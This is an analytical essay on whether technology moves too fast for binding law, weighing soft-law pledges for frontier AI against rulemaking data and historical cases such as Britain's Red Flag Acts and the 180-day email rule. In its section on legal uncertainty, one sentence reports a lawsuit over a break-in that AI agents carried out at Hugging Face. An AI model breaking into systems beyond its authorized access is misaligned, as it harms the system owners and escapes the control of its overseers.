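# Does Technology Move Too Fast for Binding Rules? The Argument and Its Historical Record

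## The argument and its four premises

Opponents of binding law for a new technology often argue that the technology changes too fast for the law to keep up, and that voluntary and flexible measures should govern it instead. People have made versions of this argument about the early internet, biotechnology and finance. It is now a standard position in debates over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

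In a recent example from Washington, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls over their models and outside audits. Trump called the promises "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advance had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive." Two weeks earlier, Johnson had urged people to "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium, according to Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026).

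On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative by unanimous consent. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards, and would have required developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz warns against legislating "hastily," but his other complaints have little to do with speed. He says that the board would hold too much power and that a federal law should deal with the patchwork of state laws. The signed commitment left room for a later law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

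### Terms

A binding rule, also called hard law, is a statute, regulation, treaty duty or court-made rule that someone can enforce by penalty, injunction or damages. Soft law covers guidelines, codes, pledges, standards and similar measures that create expectations nobody can enforce directly. Self-regulation is soft law that an industry writes and polices for itself. The September commitment is soft law, and mostly self-regulation, although the White House convened it.

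Hard and soft law overlap in practice. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020), Adam Thierer, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, treats soft law as a continuum that includes agency guidance, trial-run "sandboxes," industry certification and negotiated best practices. Much of it develops under the influence of statutes. Thierer also counts the repeal of a rule as hard law because repeal goes through the same formal procedures as enactment, which complicates some uses of the argument.

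The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. It is easily confused with the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to control, but people do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that controlling it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would not resolve this dilemma, because legislators would still not know early on what the law should require.

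### Who made the argument

Many scholars of science and technology take Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to intervene early, before a technology becomes established, and Collingridge did not offer it as a case for soft law. The modern argument owes more to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In 2011 Marchant argued that emerging technologies were developing ever faster while the legal system was, if anything, slowing down. In his account, gridlock held up legislation, courts took years to decide cases, and agencies suffered from ossification, meaning that procedure and court review had made them too slow to issue or update rules. As a result, he argued, outdated frameworks still governed some technologies, and others had no meaningful oversight. His remedy was new legal tools, so he was objecting to too little oversight as much as to bad oversight.

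Seven years later Hagemann, Skees and Thierer, in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), announced the "twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by informal, constantly changing soft law. They traced the change to the spread of microprocessors, software, sensors and networks into more and more of the economy. Much of this describes what was already happening to regulation. Thierer argues more clearly in later work that the change is good, or at least tolerable, and defends soft law as a second-best solution. Thierer writes that its success "must always be judged against the alternative," which may often be no governance at all.

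The argument also has an international version, which concerns resources as well as speed. *Soft law* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017) presents private standards and other informal tools as a substitute for treaties, on the ground that treaties take too many resources and are too difficult to negotiate for most technologies.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply the argument to AI and emphasize legislators' mistakes. They argue that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that their mistakes last because statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganize around a new law, and people who work in compliance come to support keeping it. Their main example is laws that impose duties based on the computing power used to train a model. Legislators meant these thresholds to cover a few giant models, but Dickinson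 and Frazier expect many ordinary ones to cross them. They write that "doing nothing may be the best option of all," but if legislators must act, they want laws to include expiration dates, delayed starts and compulsory reviews.

Other writers present the same choice without recommending delay. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which makes no policy recommendations, calls it an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI.

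### The four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. The speed premise: lawmaking is slower than the technology.
2. The staleness premise: binding rules written now will soon fit the technology badly.
3. The substitution premise: soft law will protect people well enough in the meantime.
4. The waiting premise: legislatures can add binding law later at an acceptable cost.

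The conclusion is that soft law, rather than new binding rules, should govern the technology for now. Advocates rarely state all four premises, but nearly all of them appeared in the events of September 29. Johnson's remark about obsolete proposals covers speed and staleness, the companies' pledge serves as a substitute for law, and the statement about codifying it "over time" implies that waiting is acceptable.

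People often mistake evidence for one premise for evidence for another. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) cites a Deloitte survey which found that US agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. This is good evidence that agencies seldom revise their rules, but weak evidence that the rules are out of date. A rule that forbids shops to misstate the weight of a bag of flour can still work after sixty years without revision. How fast a rule ages depends a great deal on what it names. A technology-neutral rule, which names a duty or a harm rather than a particular technique or device, should in principle last longer than one written for a specific technology.

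Marchant provides the most useful evidence on the substitution premise because he favors soft law but is frank about its record. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) describes a database of 634 soft-law programs for AI, which Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, tested against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The better ones tended to have credible indirect enforcement, such as a journal's refusal to publish research that breaks agreed standards, and people regarded them as legitimate. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work less well when following them costs a company money, as with guidelines against deploying AI to manipulate people. If that is right, the substitution premise is weakest where the commercial reason to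 cause harm is strongest, which is also where people would most want protection.

Marchant explains that companies might follow voluntary standards for driverless cars to keep the government from moving on to formal regulation. If advocates persuade the industry that binding law is impossible, or that no competent legislature would attempt it, they also remove one of its main reasons to comply, a tension they do not always notice.

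The waiting premise is the hardest of the four to reconcile with Collingridge's dilemma. An advocate of delay who cites the dilemma relies on its first half, the ignorance of the early years, and has to explain why the second half, the difficulty of control later on, is not a serious obstacle. That is easier for some technologies than others. A legislature can ban a cosmetic ingredient after ten years on the market with little disruption, but it cannot recall a copied file. Thierer makes a similar distinction in the 2022 paper, which says that precautionary restraints are most justifiable when the alleged harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and that "existential risks" call for quicker regulatory attention than other concerns. So one of the argument's best-known defenders does not apply it to every technology. Much of the disagreement about frontier AI is over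 whether it poses harms of this kind, and the pacing problem does not resolve that question.

### What slow lawmaking supports

The speed premise gets the most attention of the four, but by itself it does not favor soft law. Suppose a legislature needs five years to pass a statute, and a harm first appears in year three. If legislators begin at once, people go without protection for two years. If legislators wait until they see the harm, people go without it for five. In a country that could legislate in six months, waiting would leave people unprotected for only six months. The slower lawmaking is, the longer people go unprotected when legislators wait, so slowness alone is a reason to start early.

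Defenders of the argument can reply that legislators who begin in year zero do not know what they are legislating about. That may well be true, but it is the staleness premise, which the defenders have to establish separately.

Slow legislatures are also a reason for delegated rulemaking, in which a legislature sets the duty and lets an agency write and revise the details. If the agency can revise its rules in one year while the legislature needs five, the details are never much more than a year behind. Marchant's claim about ossification is a reply to this, and Thierer similarly argues that Congress already delegates most decisions to agencies and that the agencies are overwhelmed too. Either could be right, but the dispute is then about the staffing, procedure and legal powers of particular agencies rather than the speed of technology, and a legislature can change all three.

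Who makes the argument also matters. An observer who expects Congress not to act can fairly compare soft law with nothing, as the Mercatus Center did for driverless cars after two federal bills had largely stalled and left what it called a governance void. But the Speaker of the House has a large say in how fast the House moves, and Cruz stopped Warner's bill with a single objection. For someone who can pass or block a law, the relevant comparison is between the voluntary pledge and that law. A legislator in that position who cites the slowness of Congress is treating their own decision as something outside their control.

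### Two arguments that are easily confused with it

People often conflate the pacing argument with two other claims, that the technology is harmless or that existing general law already covers it. Trump made both claims at the September event. Duball reports that he predicted people would use frontier models "for the good," and said that when they did not, "we are going to nab them," naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

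A harmless technology needs neither binding rules nor soft law, however fast it moves. If fraud, negligence or product-liability law already covers a technology, binding rules govern it and the dispute is over whether to add more. Dickinson and Frazier largely take this second position. They would rather leave AI harms to courts applying general liability law than to voluntary codes, so by the definitions above they prefer one kind of hard law to another.

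One way to tell which argument a speaker is making is to ask whether they would accept a statute if the technology stopped changing for ten years. Someone who sincerely holds the pacing argument should have no objection in principle, while someone who thinks the technology is safe, or that courts are already handling it adequately, would still object. Evidence about the pace of change should not affect the second person's view.

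### Four kinds of legal problem

"The law has fallen behind" can mean several things. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds, listed in the left-hand column below. Whether soft law could fix a problem depends on its kind.

| Legal problem | Example | Could soft law fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new activity may need special laws | Railroads in the 1800s endangered their workers and the towns they ran through | Yes, if companies comply |
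| Nobody is sure how existing rules apply | Does data stored in a computer count as a "writing"? | Partly. A code can guide conduct, but only a court or legislature can settle the question |
| Existing rules cover too much or too little | A traffic rule written for drivers meets a car without one | It can fill a gap. It cannot release anyone from a rule that reaches too far |
| The reason for a rule has disappeared | A limit rations something that is no longer scarce | No. Someone has to repeal or amend the rule |

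The pacing argument is most plausible in the first row, where no suitable rule exists and a voluntary code might serve until one does. It is much weaker in the last row, which covers obsolete statutes. These are the most vivid evidence that law lags behind technology, but a voluntary code cannot remove them. That takes repeal, which is hard law by Thierer's own definition.

Uncertainty about existing rules is already a problem for AI. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock offering, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harms from chatbots. In California, plaintiffs have sued OpenAI under a state computer-fraud statute over a break-in that its AI agents carried out at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense, a legal question that a pledge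 by OpenAI could not settle.

Bennett Moses also objects to the usual picture of law and technology as runners in a race that law always loses. The picture treats each as a single thing at a measurable stage of progress, and she finds nothing in the literature to justify this. She does accept its insight that many legal problems arise when technology makes new conduct possible. Some critics go further and regard the story of lagging law as convenient for companies that would prefer not to have rules, but her objection applies equally to people who tell it in good faith.

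To test the speed premise, one needs to know how often the technology changes in a respect that the rule depends on. The usual evidence instead compares the months between product releases with the years between statutes, which measure different things. Ten new versions of a product may not affect a rule against deceiving customers, but a single change may make a rule unworkable if it defines the product by a component that engineers have stopped using. The law also has no single speed, because legislatures, agencies and courts work on different schedules. Bennett Moses concludes that careful drafting is not enough and that the whole system of agencies, courts and law-reform bodies needs to be designed.

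### What a historical case can show

Most technologies raise no legal problems. Bennett Moses gives the example of the electric can opener, which saved people time and required no change to any statute. Lawyers study the technologies that produced lawsuits, scandals or new agencies, so a tally of famous cases will exaggerate how often law falls behind. Successful voluntary codes and statutes are also easy to miss, because they leave no disaster to write about.

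The other difficulty is that we usually can't observe what would have happened under the opposite policy. An industry that flourished under light rules might also have flourished under stricter ones, and a hurried statute might have failed where a voluntary code did. A single case, however dramatic, rarely shows whether a different policy would have changed the outcome.

Comparisons of the same technology under different rules are better evidence, whether between two countries, between two states, or within one country before and after a law took effect. But they have faults too. Places that choose strict rules differ in other ways from places that do not. A government may also choose soft law because it already expects little harm, which makes soft law look more effective than it was. And as Dickinson and Frazier point out, a market as large as California or the European Union can in effect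 set rules for everyone, because companies find it simpler to follow one standard everywhere. The rule then partly applies in places that never adopted it, so a comparison will understate its benefits and drawbacks.

The evidence also has to match the premise. Dates can show whether lawmaking was slow. Evidence of staleness comes from the text of a rule and from what courts and agencies later had to do with it. Testing substitution requires knowing who complied and who was harmed, and testing the premise about waiting requires comparing the losses under a late law with those under an early one. One premise can hold while another fails in the same case. For example, a statute may have aged badly in a field where the voluntary code failed too.

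## Is lawmaking too slow?

The claim that lawmaking is too slow applies both to legislatures and to the agencies that write detailed rules under their statutes. Agencies make more of the rules, with US federal agencies publishing over 2,000 final rules in an average year. Delegated rulemaking can make up for a slow Congress only if these agencies have not ossified, and researchers have tested whether they have by studying thousands of rules.

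### The theory of ossification

Most federal agencies make rules by a procedure called notice and comment. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, an agency first publishes a proposed rule and cites the statute that authorizes it. The public then comments, and the agency publishes the final rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a "major" rule with a large effect on the economy.

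Rulemaking doesn't need to take years. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity set out the theory of ossification, which holds that presidents and courts made the procedure much more burdensome from the 1970s on. Presidents demanded cost-benefit analysis of major rules and had the White House budget office review drafts. Courts began to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning. They required an agency to explain its choice in detail, consider alternatives and justify any departure from past decisions, and they could strike down a rule if they found the explanation inadequate. An agency that expects years of work and a good chance of losing in court has reason not to make a rule at all.

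Agencies explain their rules at greater length than they used to. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) found that the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards. In a 1959 rule for two national parks, the Service said little more than that it had considered "all relevant matters presented." Its 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, included nearly 6,000 words of replies to comments and about as many of history and justification. Longer explanations take time to write, but they also let people see how the agency responded to their objections.

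### How fast agencies finish rules

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, both professors at the University of Wisconsin, have done much of the measuring. Their first large test, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They tracked rules through the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules agencies are working on. They compared rules that had to pass extra hurdles, such as White House review, with rules that did not, controlling for differences in budgets, deadlines and agencies.

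The law professor Cary Coglianese, reviewing the study in *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review), reports that it covered 14,495 rules and that agencies finished most of them well within two years. Rules that went through White House review moved faster on average than the others. Review was associated with further delay only among the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. The Yackees suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will review. If so, the faster average reflects that priority more than the time review itself takes.

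Those data start in 1983, after ossification had supposedly set in, so they cannot show whether agencies were once faster. For the 2012 study, the Yackees therefore collected all 2,792 notice-and-comment rules that the Interior Department proposed from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years before 1976 with the years from 1976 on. The department issued more final rules in the later period, about 94 a year from 1976 to 1990, compared with about 62 a year from 1955 to 1975. It completed about the same share of its proposals, 89 percent in the early period and 88 percent in the later one.

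But the agency did slow down. Before 1976 it finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and afterwards only about 40 percent. The time it took to finish 90 percent of its rules rose from about one year to about two. The Yackees regard this as tolerable, since only 17 rules in the whole set took five years or more. McGarity told them over dinner that their comparison was wrong because he was claiming that agencies are slower than they should be, regardless of how fast they were in the 1950s. The Yackees doubt that anyone could test that claim.

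Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* and concluded that state agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. Leaders may describe their own agencies too favorably, so the survey is weaker evidence than the dates of actual rules. Still, its results fit one official estimate, from the Missouri Department of Agriculture's *Typical Timeline for Rulemaking*, that an ordinary state rule takes 166 to 269 days to take effect.

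### Pierce's reply

The administrative law scholar Richard Pierce answered the Interior study in the same journal with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He accepts the study's data but rejects its conclusion, for two main reasons.

One objection is that the Yackees measured only from the published proposal, by which time an agency may have spent years preparing a rule that will survive in court. Pierce cites a study of 90 rules by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which this preparation averaged four years and the stage after the proposal a year and a half. Applying that ratio to Interior, he estimates that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. That inference is weak, because the EPA rules set emission standards for toxic air pollutants and much of Interior's work is simpler. The Yackees later found that when a new statute led Interior to propose a rule,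 the median wait for the first proposal was 19 months, which suggests a total nearer two or three years.

Pierce's other objection is stronger. He says that ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. An average over thousands of routine rules hides them. He admits that believers in ossification, himself included, have often described it too broadly. A binding rule for AI developers would probably be high-stakes and controversial, so the slow cases matter more for AI than the average does.

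Pierce asked for someone to measure high-stakes rules from the beginning, and a study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, partly does so. It timed 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014, starting from their first appearance in the Unified Agenda. The median was 401 days, and 46 percent took less than a year. About 11 percent took more than five years, and the four rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which usually faces strong resistance from industry, averaged a decade. The study argues that agencies make rules too easily and opposes speeding them up, so a short median helps its case. Agencies can also start work before they list a rule, and 361 is far below the thousand or so rules that Pierce's figure implies for ten years. Even so, the slowness Pierce describes seems real but concentrated in a few agencies and disputes.

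Pierce also proposes judging whether rulemaking is too slow by whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets in statutes. By a 1985 count, the EPA had met only 17 percent of 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act. This is good evidence that the EPA acted later than Congress wanted, but weaker evidence that procedure caused the delay, since Congress sometimes sets deadlines no agency could meet. An official who worked on endangered-species rules told the Yackees that court deadlines got absolute priority, while the agency could miss a congressional deadline without much risk. The count also doesn't distinguish a rule that is a week late from one that is ten years late.

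An administration can move quickly on rules it cares about. By Cato's count, agencies completed 61 major rules under the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act by the end of 2012, little more than two years after Congress passed the two laws. In an emergency, agencies can skip the proposal and take comments afterwards. GAO found that they issued 128 of 1,177 major rules this way between January 2013 and January 2025, 55 of them in response to COVID-19. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines for rules when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

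### Rules that nobody started

Both sides measure delay only in rules that agencies at least proposed. If ossification deters agencies from acting, much of the damage will be rules they never proposed, which have no dates to compare. The Yackees conceded this in 2012 and later found a way to look for such rules.

Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, identified 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department power to make rules. The department had issued final rules citing 160 of them, or 41 percent. Most of the statutes said only that the department "may" make rules, and it may not have needed the powers it left unused. More worryingly, it issued no final rule under 27 of the 72 statutes that ordered it to act.

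Giving the department more time would not have helped much. When the Yackees looked only at statutes passed by 1980, which gave Interior at least ten years to produce a proposal, the shares hardly changed. Interior usually acted within a few years or not at all. The figures show that an agency may never act on a delegation, a weakness in delegated rulemaking that has little to do with the pace of technology. It is unclear from the figures whether fear of the courts, lack of money or lack of interest was to blame. Congress can improve the odds by ordering a rule and setting a deadline, but only 27 of the 390 statutes contained one.

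### How long legislatures take

Times in the table below start from the first formal proposal. In the United States that is the first bill, even if it failed and was later reintroduced. In the European Union it is the European Commission's proposal, and in China it is the first official draft or its first reading.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Applied | Proposal to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
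| **United States** | | | | |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | July 1998 | October 1998 | April 2000 | 3 months |
| GENIUS Act (stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency) | February 2025 | July 2025 | By January 2027 | 5 months |
| Take It Down Act (intimate images shared without consent) | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 for platforms | 11 months |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | December 1995 | May 2008 | From May 2009 | 12 years 5 months |
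| SELF DRIVE Act (driverless cars) | July 2017 | Never; expired January 2019 | – | – |
| **European Union** | | | | |
| Digital COVID Certificate Regulation | March 2021 | June 2021 | July 2021 | 3 months |
| Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | September 2022 | May 2023 | 21 months |
| AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | 38 months |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 51 months |
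| ePrivacy Regulation | January 2017 | Never; Commission announced withdrawal February 2025 | – | – |
| **China** | | | | |
| Interim measures on generative AI (agency regulation) | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 3 months |
| Personal Information Protection Law | October 2020 | August 2021 | November 2021 | 10 months |
| Property Law | December 2002 | March 2007 | October 2007 | 51 months |

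These examples are too few and too varied to give an average, but they show that all three systems can adopt a binding measure in about three months. Procedure alone therefore cannot explain why the same institutions spent years on other measures.

The American law on genetic discrimination is the clearest case of a delay that a faster procedure would not have prevented. The Senate passed versions of it in 2003 and 2005 with no votes against, but House leaders did not bring them to a vote. Congress passed the law about 16 months after control of the House changed hands. The same was true of the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on driverless cars, which the House passed six weeks after its introduction but the Senate never voted on.

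Lawmaking can be slow outside democracies too. China's Property Law took as long as the GDPR. Critics attacked a 2005 draft as a betrayal of socialism, and China's leaders kept it off the legislature's agenda the following year. China's generative AI measures took three months, partly because agencies could issue them without a legislative vote.

The quick laws had advantages that a broad AI statute may lack. The COVID certificate responded to an emergency, and the children's privacy law was narrow enough for congressional leaders to attach it to a large spending bill. Measuring from the formal proposal also leaves out earlier work, including failed bills on related subjects. A legislature should expect to spend years on a disputed, technical subject, and a company may release several generations of a product in that time.

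The wait between a law's adoption and its application is partly deliberate. Legislators gave companies two years to prepare for the GDPR, and gave the Federal Trade Commission time to write detailed rules for children's websites. People still go without the law's protection in the meantime, so the wait should count toward the total, which for the GDPR is then 76 months.

### From first flight to the first federal law

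Longer historical lags look like stronger evidence that lawmaking is too slow. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and more than 22 years passed before President Calvin Coolidge signed the first federal law on aviation safety, the Air Commerce Act, in May 1926.

For much of that time there was little civil aviation to regulate, though exhibition flyers had frequent accidents. Legislatures could still act, and Britain and the state of Connecticut both passed aviation statutes in 1911. By the 1920s leaders of the American industry were asking for federal safety rules because they thought the public would not trust airplanes without them. Their opponents distrusted federal power or wanted to leave the matter to the states, and earlier bills failed. In September 1925 Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation, and eight months later the Act was law. Disagreement and low priority account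 for far more of the 22 years than the time it takes to pass a bill.

Steamboat regulation shows the same contrast between a slow legislature and a fast agency. Robert Fulton began a commercial service in 1807, and boiler explosions were soon killing many people. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852, 45 years after Fulton's service began. The 1852 law created a board of inspectors whose decisions no federal court could review. Within five years, Pierce notes, the board had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. He contrasts it with the modern auto-safety agency, which took almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. The comparison supports his complaint about the courts, although the inspectors also had the advantage of dealing with a single, obvious problem.

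Measuring from a technology's invention makes lawmaking look slower than it is, because the count includes years when hardly anyone used the technology. Measuring from the first bill avoids this but leaves out the time before legislators noticed a problem. The first major federal bill on computer crime was introduced in 1977, and Congress passed the first federal statute in 1984. Florida had passed its own law in 1978.

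### Is soft law faster?

Soft law is not consistently quicker than binding law when both are timed the same way, from the first public step to the finished text. The argument for soft law depends on it being quicker, and people often assume that it is.

| Voluntary code or standard | First public step | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI commitments | May 2023 | Companies signed in July 2023 | 11 weeks |
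| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | May 2023 | Published October 2023 | 5 months |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | Published July 2025, two months late | 9 months |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency, NIST | July 2021 | Published January 2023 | 18 months |
| IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethics in system design | June 2016 | Published September 2021 | 5 years 3 months |
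| "Do Not Track" standard for web browsers | September 2011 | Working group closed in January 2019 without agreeing on a standard | 7 years 4 months |

The quickest of these soft-law efforts, a short list of promises that a few companies convened by the White House were willing to make, took less time than nearly every statute. Where the work needed agreement between people with opposed interests, soft law took as long as legislation. The Do Not Track group brought together advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates, who could not agree on what the signal should require a website to do. Unlike a legislature, which can outvote a minority, a standards body that works by consensus has to persuade the minority or give up.

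Technical standards can also delay the binding law that depends on them. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for detailed standards to help companies comply with the AI Act. The deadline was April 2025, and the bodies missed it.

Soft law does have a speed advantage after adoption. A company can start keeping a promise on the day it signs, without waiting for an agency to write rules, and it can revise its own policy in an afternoon. But it can weaken the policy just as quickly, and a signature doesn't show that anything has changed inside the company.

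If ossification were severe, agencies should have been turning to soft law, such as guidance and policy statements, instead of issuing rules. Yackee and Yackee cite a study of five agencies from 1996 to 2006 that found about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred binding rules. None of the eleven Interior regulators they interviewed in 2010 saw guidance as a substitute for a rule, mainly because courts deferred more to rules that had been through notice and comment. The Supreme Court ended the main form of that deference in 2024, so agencies may now have less reason to prefer rules.

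Broad, contested legislation often takes years and sometimes never passes, but lawmaking procedure allows for faster action. Soft law is faster mainly where the companies concerned already agree. Where they don't, a government that chooses a voluntary code for speed may wait as long as it would have for a statute, and then be unable to enforce the result.

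## Rules that went out of date, and rules built to be revised

A legislature can act promptly and still produce a rule that makes little sense ten years later. The staleness premise is that this normally happens to binding rules for a fast-moving technology. Its defenders have some good examples, in which legislators' assumptions about a technology became false long before anyone changed the law.

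### Britain's Red Flag Acts

The Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to run a self-propelled vehicle on a British road. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag to warn people with horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour, or two in towns.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the vehicles Parliament had in mind as steam traction engines, some weighing 12 to 14 tons. Members spoke of fatal accidents in narrow lanes and assumed that road vehicles would remain like these. By 1886 Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler had built light cars with internal combustion engines, but the Act still classed a one-ton car as a locomotive. In 1878 Parliament had dropped the flag and reduced how far ahead the person had to walk to 20 yards. Someone still had to walk in front until 1896, when a new act allowed light vehicles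 to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

The restrictions lasted 31 years, but they were clearly out of date for only about the last ten. Some were doubtful from the beginning. In the 1865 debate, a member named Ayrton argued that engines travelling through London at two miles an hour would obstruct traffic more than engines going ten. Carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, had also lobbied for strict limits. So part of the damage came from bad judgment and protection of incumbents, which can produce bad laws even when technology changes slowly. Commentators have long blamed the Acts for Britain's late start in making cars. Lindsey repeats this claim without trying to prove it.

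### Utah's digital signatures

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act, the first of its kind, on March 9, 1995. *Misplaced Priorities*, a law review article on the Act, describes a system in which people would sign documents using public-key encryption. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. Businesses called certification authorities would vouch that a key belonged to a particular person, and online databases would hold the records. The original Act even endorsed a particular certificate format, X.509, according to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation*. Critics warned that this would discourage later inventions, and that a few companies owned the patents on the encryption.

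The scheme depended on a market in certificates that did not yet exist. Government Technology reported a prediction that national banks would certify high-value signatures for high fees, while a body shop on the corner would sell keys for small fees. That market hardly developed, because most people buying things online were content to click a button. The scheme wrongly assumed that ordinary people would pay to sign things with this technique, though web browsers still use its X.509 certificates to check that a website is genuine.

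Utah repealed the Act in 2006, after 11 years, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*. The Act had already been redundant for some time. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, had issued the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). According to *Washington's Electronic Signature Act*, it did so because state laws varied and some recognized only signatures that followed set security protocols. Congress passed a similar federal law, known as E-SIGN, in June 2000. Under both laws, a signature is any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Even a mouse click can count, as FindLaw's *Electronic Signature Standards Create Contracting Options* notes.

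These technology-neutral rules have lasted better. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) wrote that they had come through a surge of court cases "with flags flying," but that it was still difficult to prove that an electronic signature belongs to a specific person. Utah's certificates were meant to solve that problem, so neutrality had a drawback. Freedman (2001) had already complained in *The Electronic Signatures Act* that E-SIGN was confusing and contained inconsistent standards.

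### Email older than 180 days

Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, US police needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, to obtain an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For an older email, they needed only a subpoena, provided they notified the account holder, and they could often delay that notice.

The 180-day line was defensible in 1986. Storage was expensive, so people downloaded their email and the provider kept its copy only briefly. Congress assumed that a message left with the provider for six months was either abandoned or more like a business record than a private letter. In 2004, Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged people to keep everything. From then on, if not earlier, the 180-day line gave years of private correspondence weaker protection.

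In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. The ruling was binding in only four states, though large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere. Three years later a Justice Department official told Congress that the 180-day distinction had no principled basis. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to abolish it, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The distinction was still in the statute almost four decades after Congress adopted it.

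The email rule is the most awkward of these cases for defenders of binding law, because it went out of date even though it named no device or product. It set a number of days that made sense only while storage was expensive. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives other examples of laws that look neutral but make assumptions about technology. A rule that truckers must stop regularly to sleep, for instance, assumes that trucks have human drivers. Still, soft law could not have fixed the email rule. A subpoena is compulsory, and providers could safely refuse one only because they had a court ruling to rely on.

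### Binding and rigid

These cases show that some binding rules age badly. The argument for soft law depends on a stronger claim, that rules age badly because they are binding. But an enforceable rule is rigid only if its wording ties it to one state of technology or if it is very hard to change. E-SIGN is as binding as Utah's Act was, but much less rigid. A voluntary standard that specifies one technique can go out of date as fast as a statute that does the same, although the standard is usually easier to replace.

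Crootof and Ard distinguish two choices about wording that people often confuse. A legislature can write a bright-line rule, which settles in advance what the law forbids, or an open-ended standard, such as a duty to act reasonably, which leaves the details to whoever applies it. It can also choose whether to name a technology. The table, adapted from their examples, shows all the combinations.

| | Names a technology | Technology-neutral |
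|---|---|---|
| **Bright-line rule** | No AK-47s in the park | No noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. |
| **Open-ended standard** | People using leaf blowers must take reasonable steps to limit the nuisance | No activities in the park that might hurt others |

Open-ended standards cope better with surprises, but people may not know what they require. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) mentions the example of Montana, which from 1995 to 1998 had no numerical daytime speed limit and instead required drivers to travel at a reasonable and prudent speed. The state's supreme court struck down the law because it was too vague for drivers to know what it prohibited, and the legislature went back to numerical limits.

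Bright-line rules are easier to obey and enforce, but also easier to avoid, because people can design products that fall just outside them. A number chosen this year may also look arbitrary in five years, which is a risk for AI bills that set thresholds of computing power or cost.

### How far neutral drafting can go

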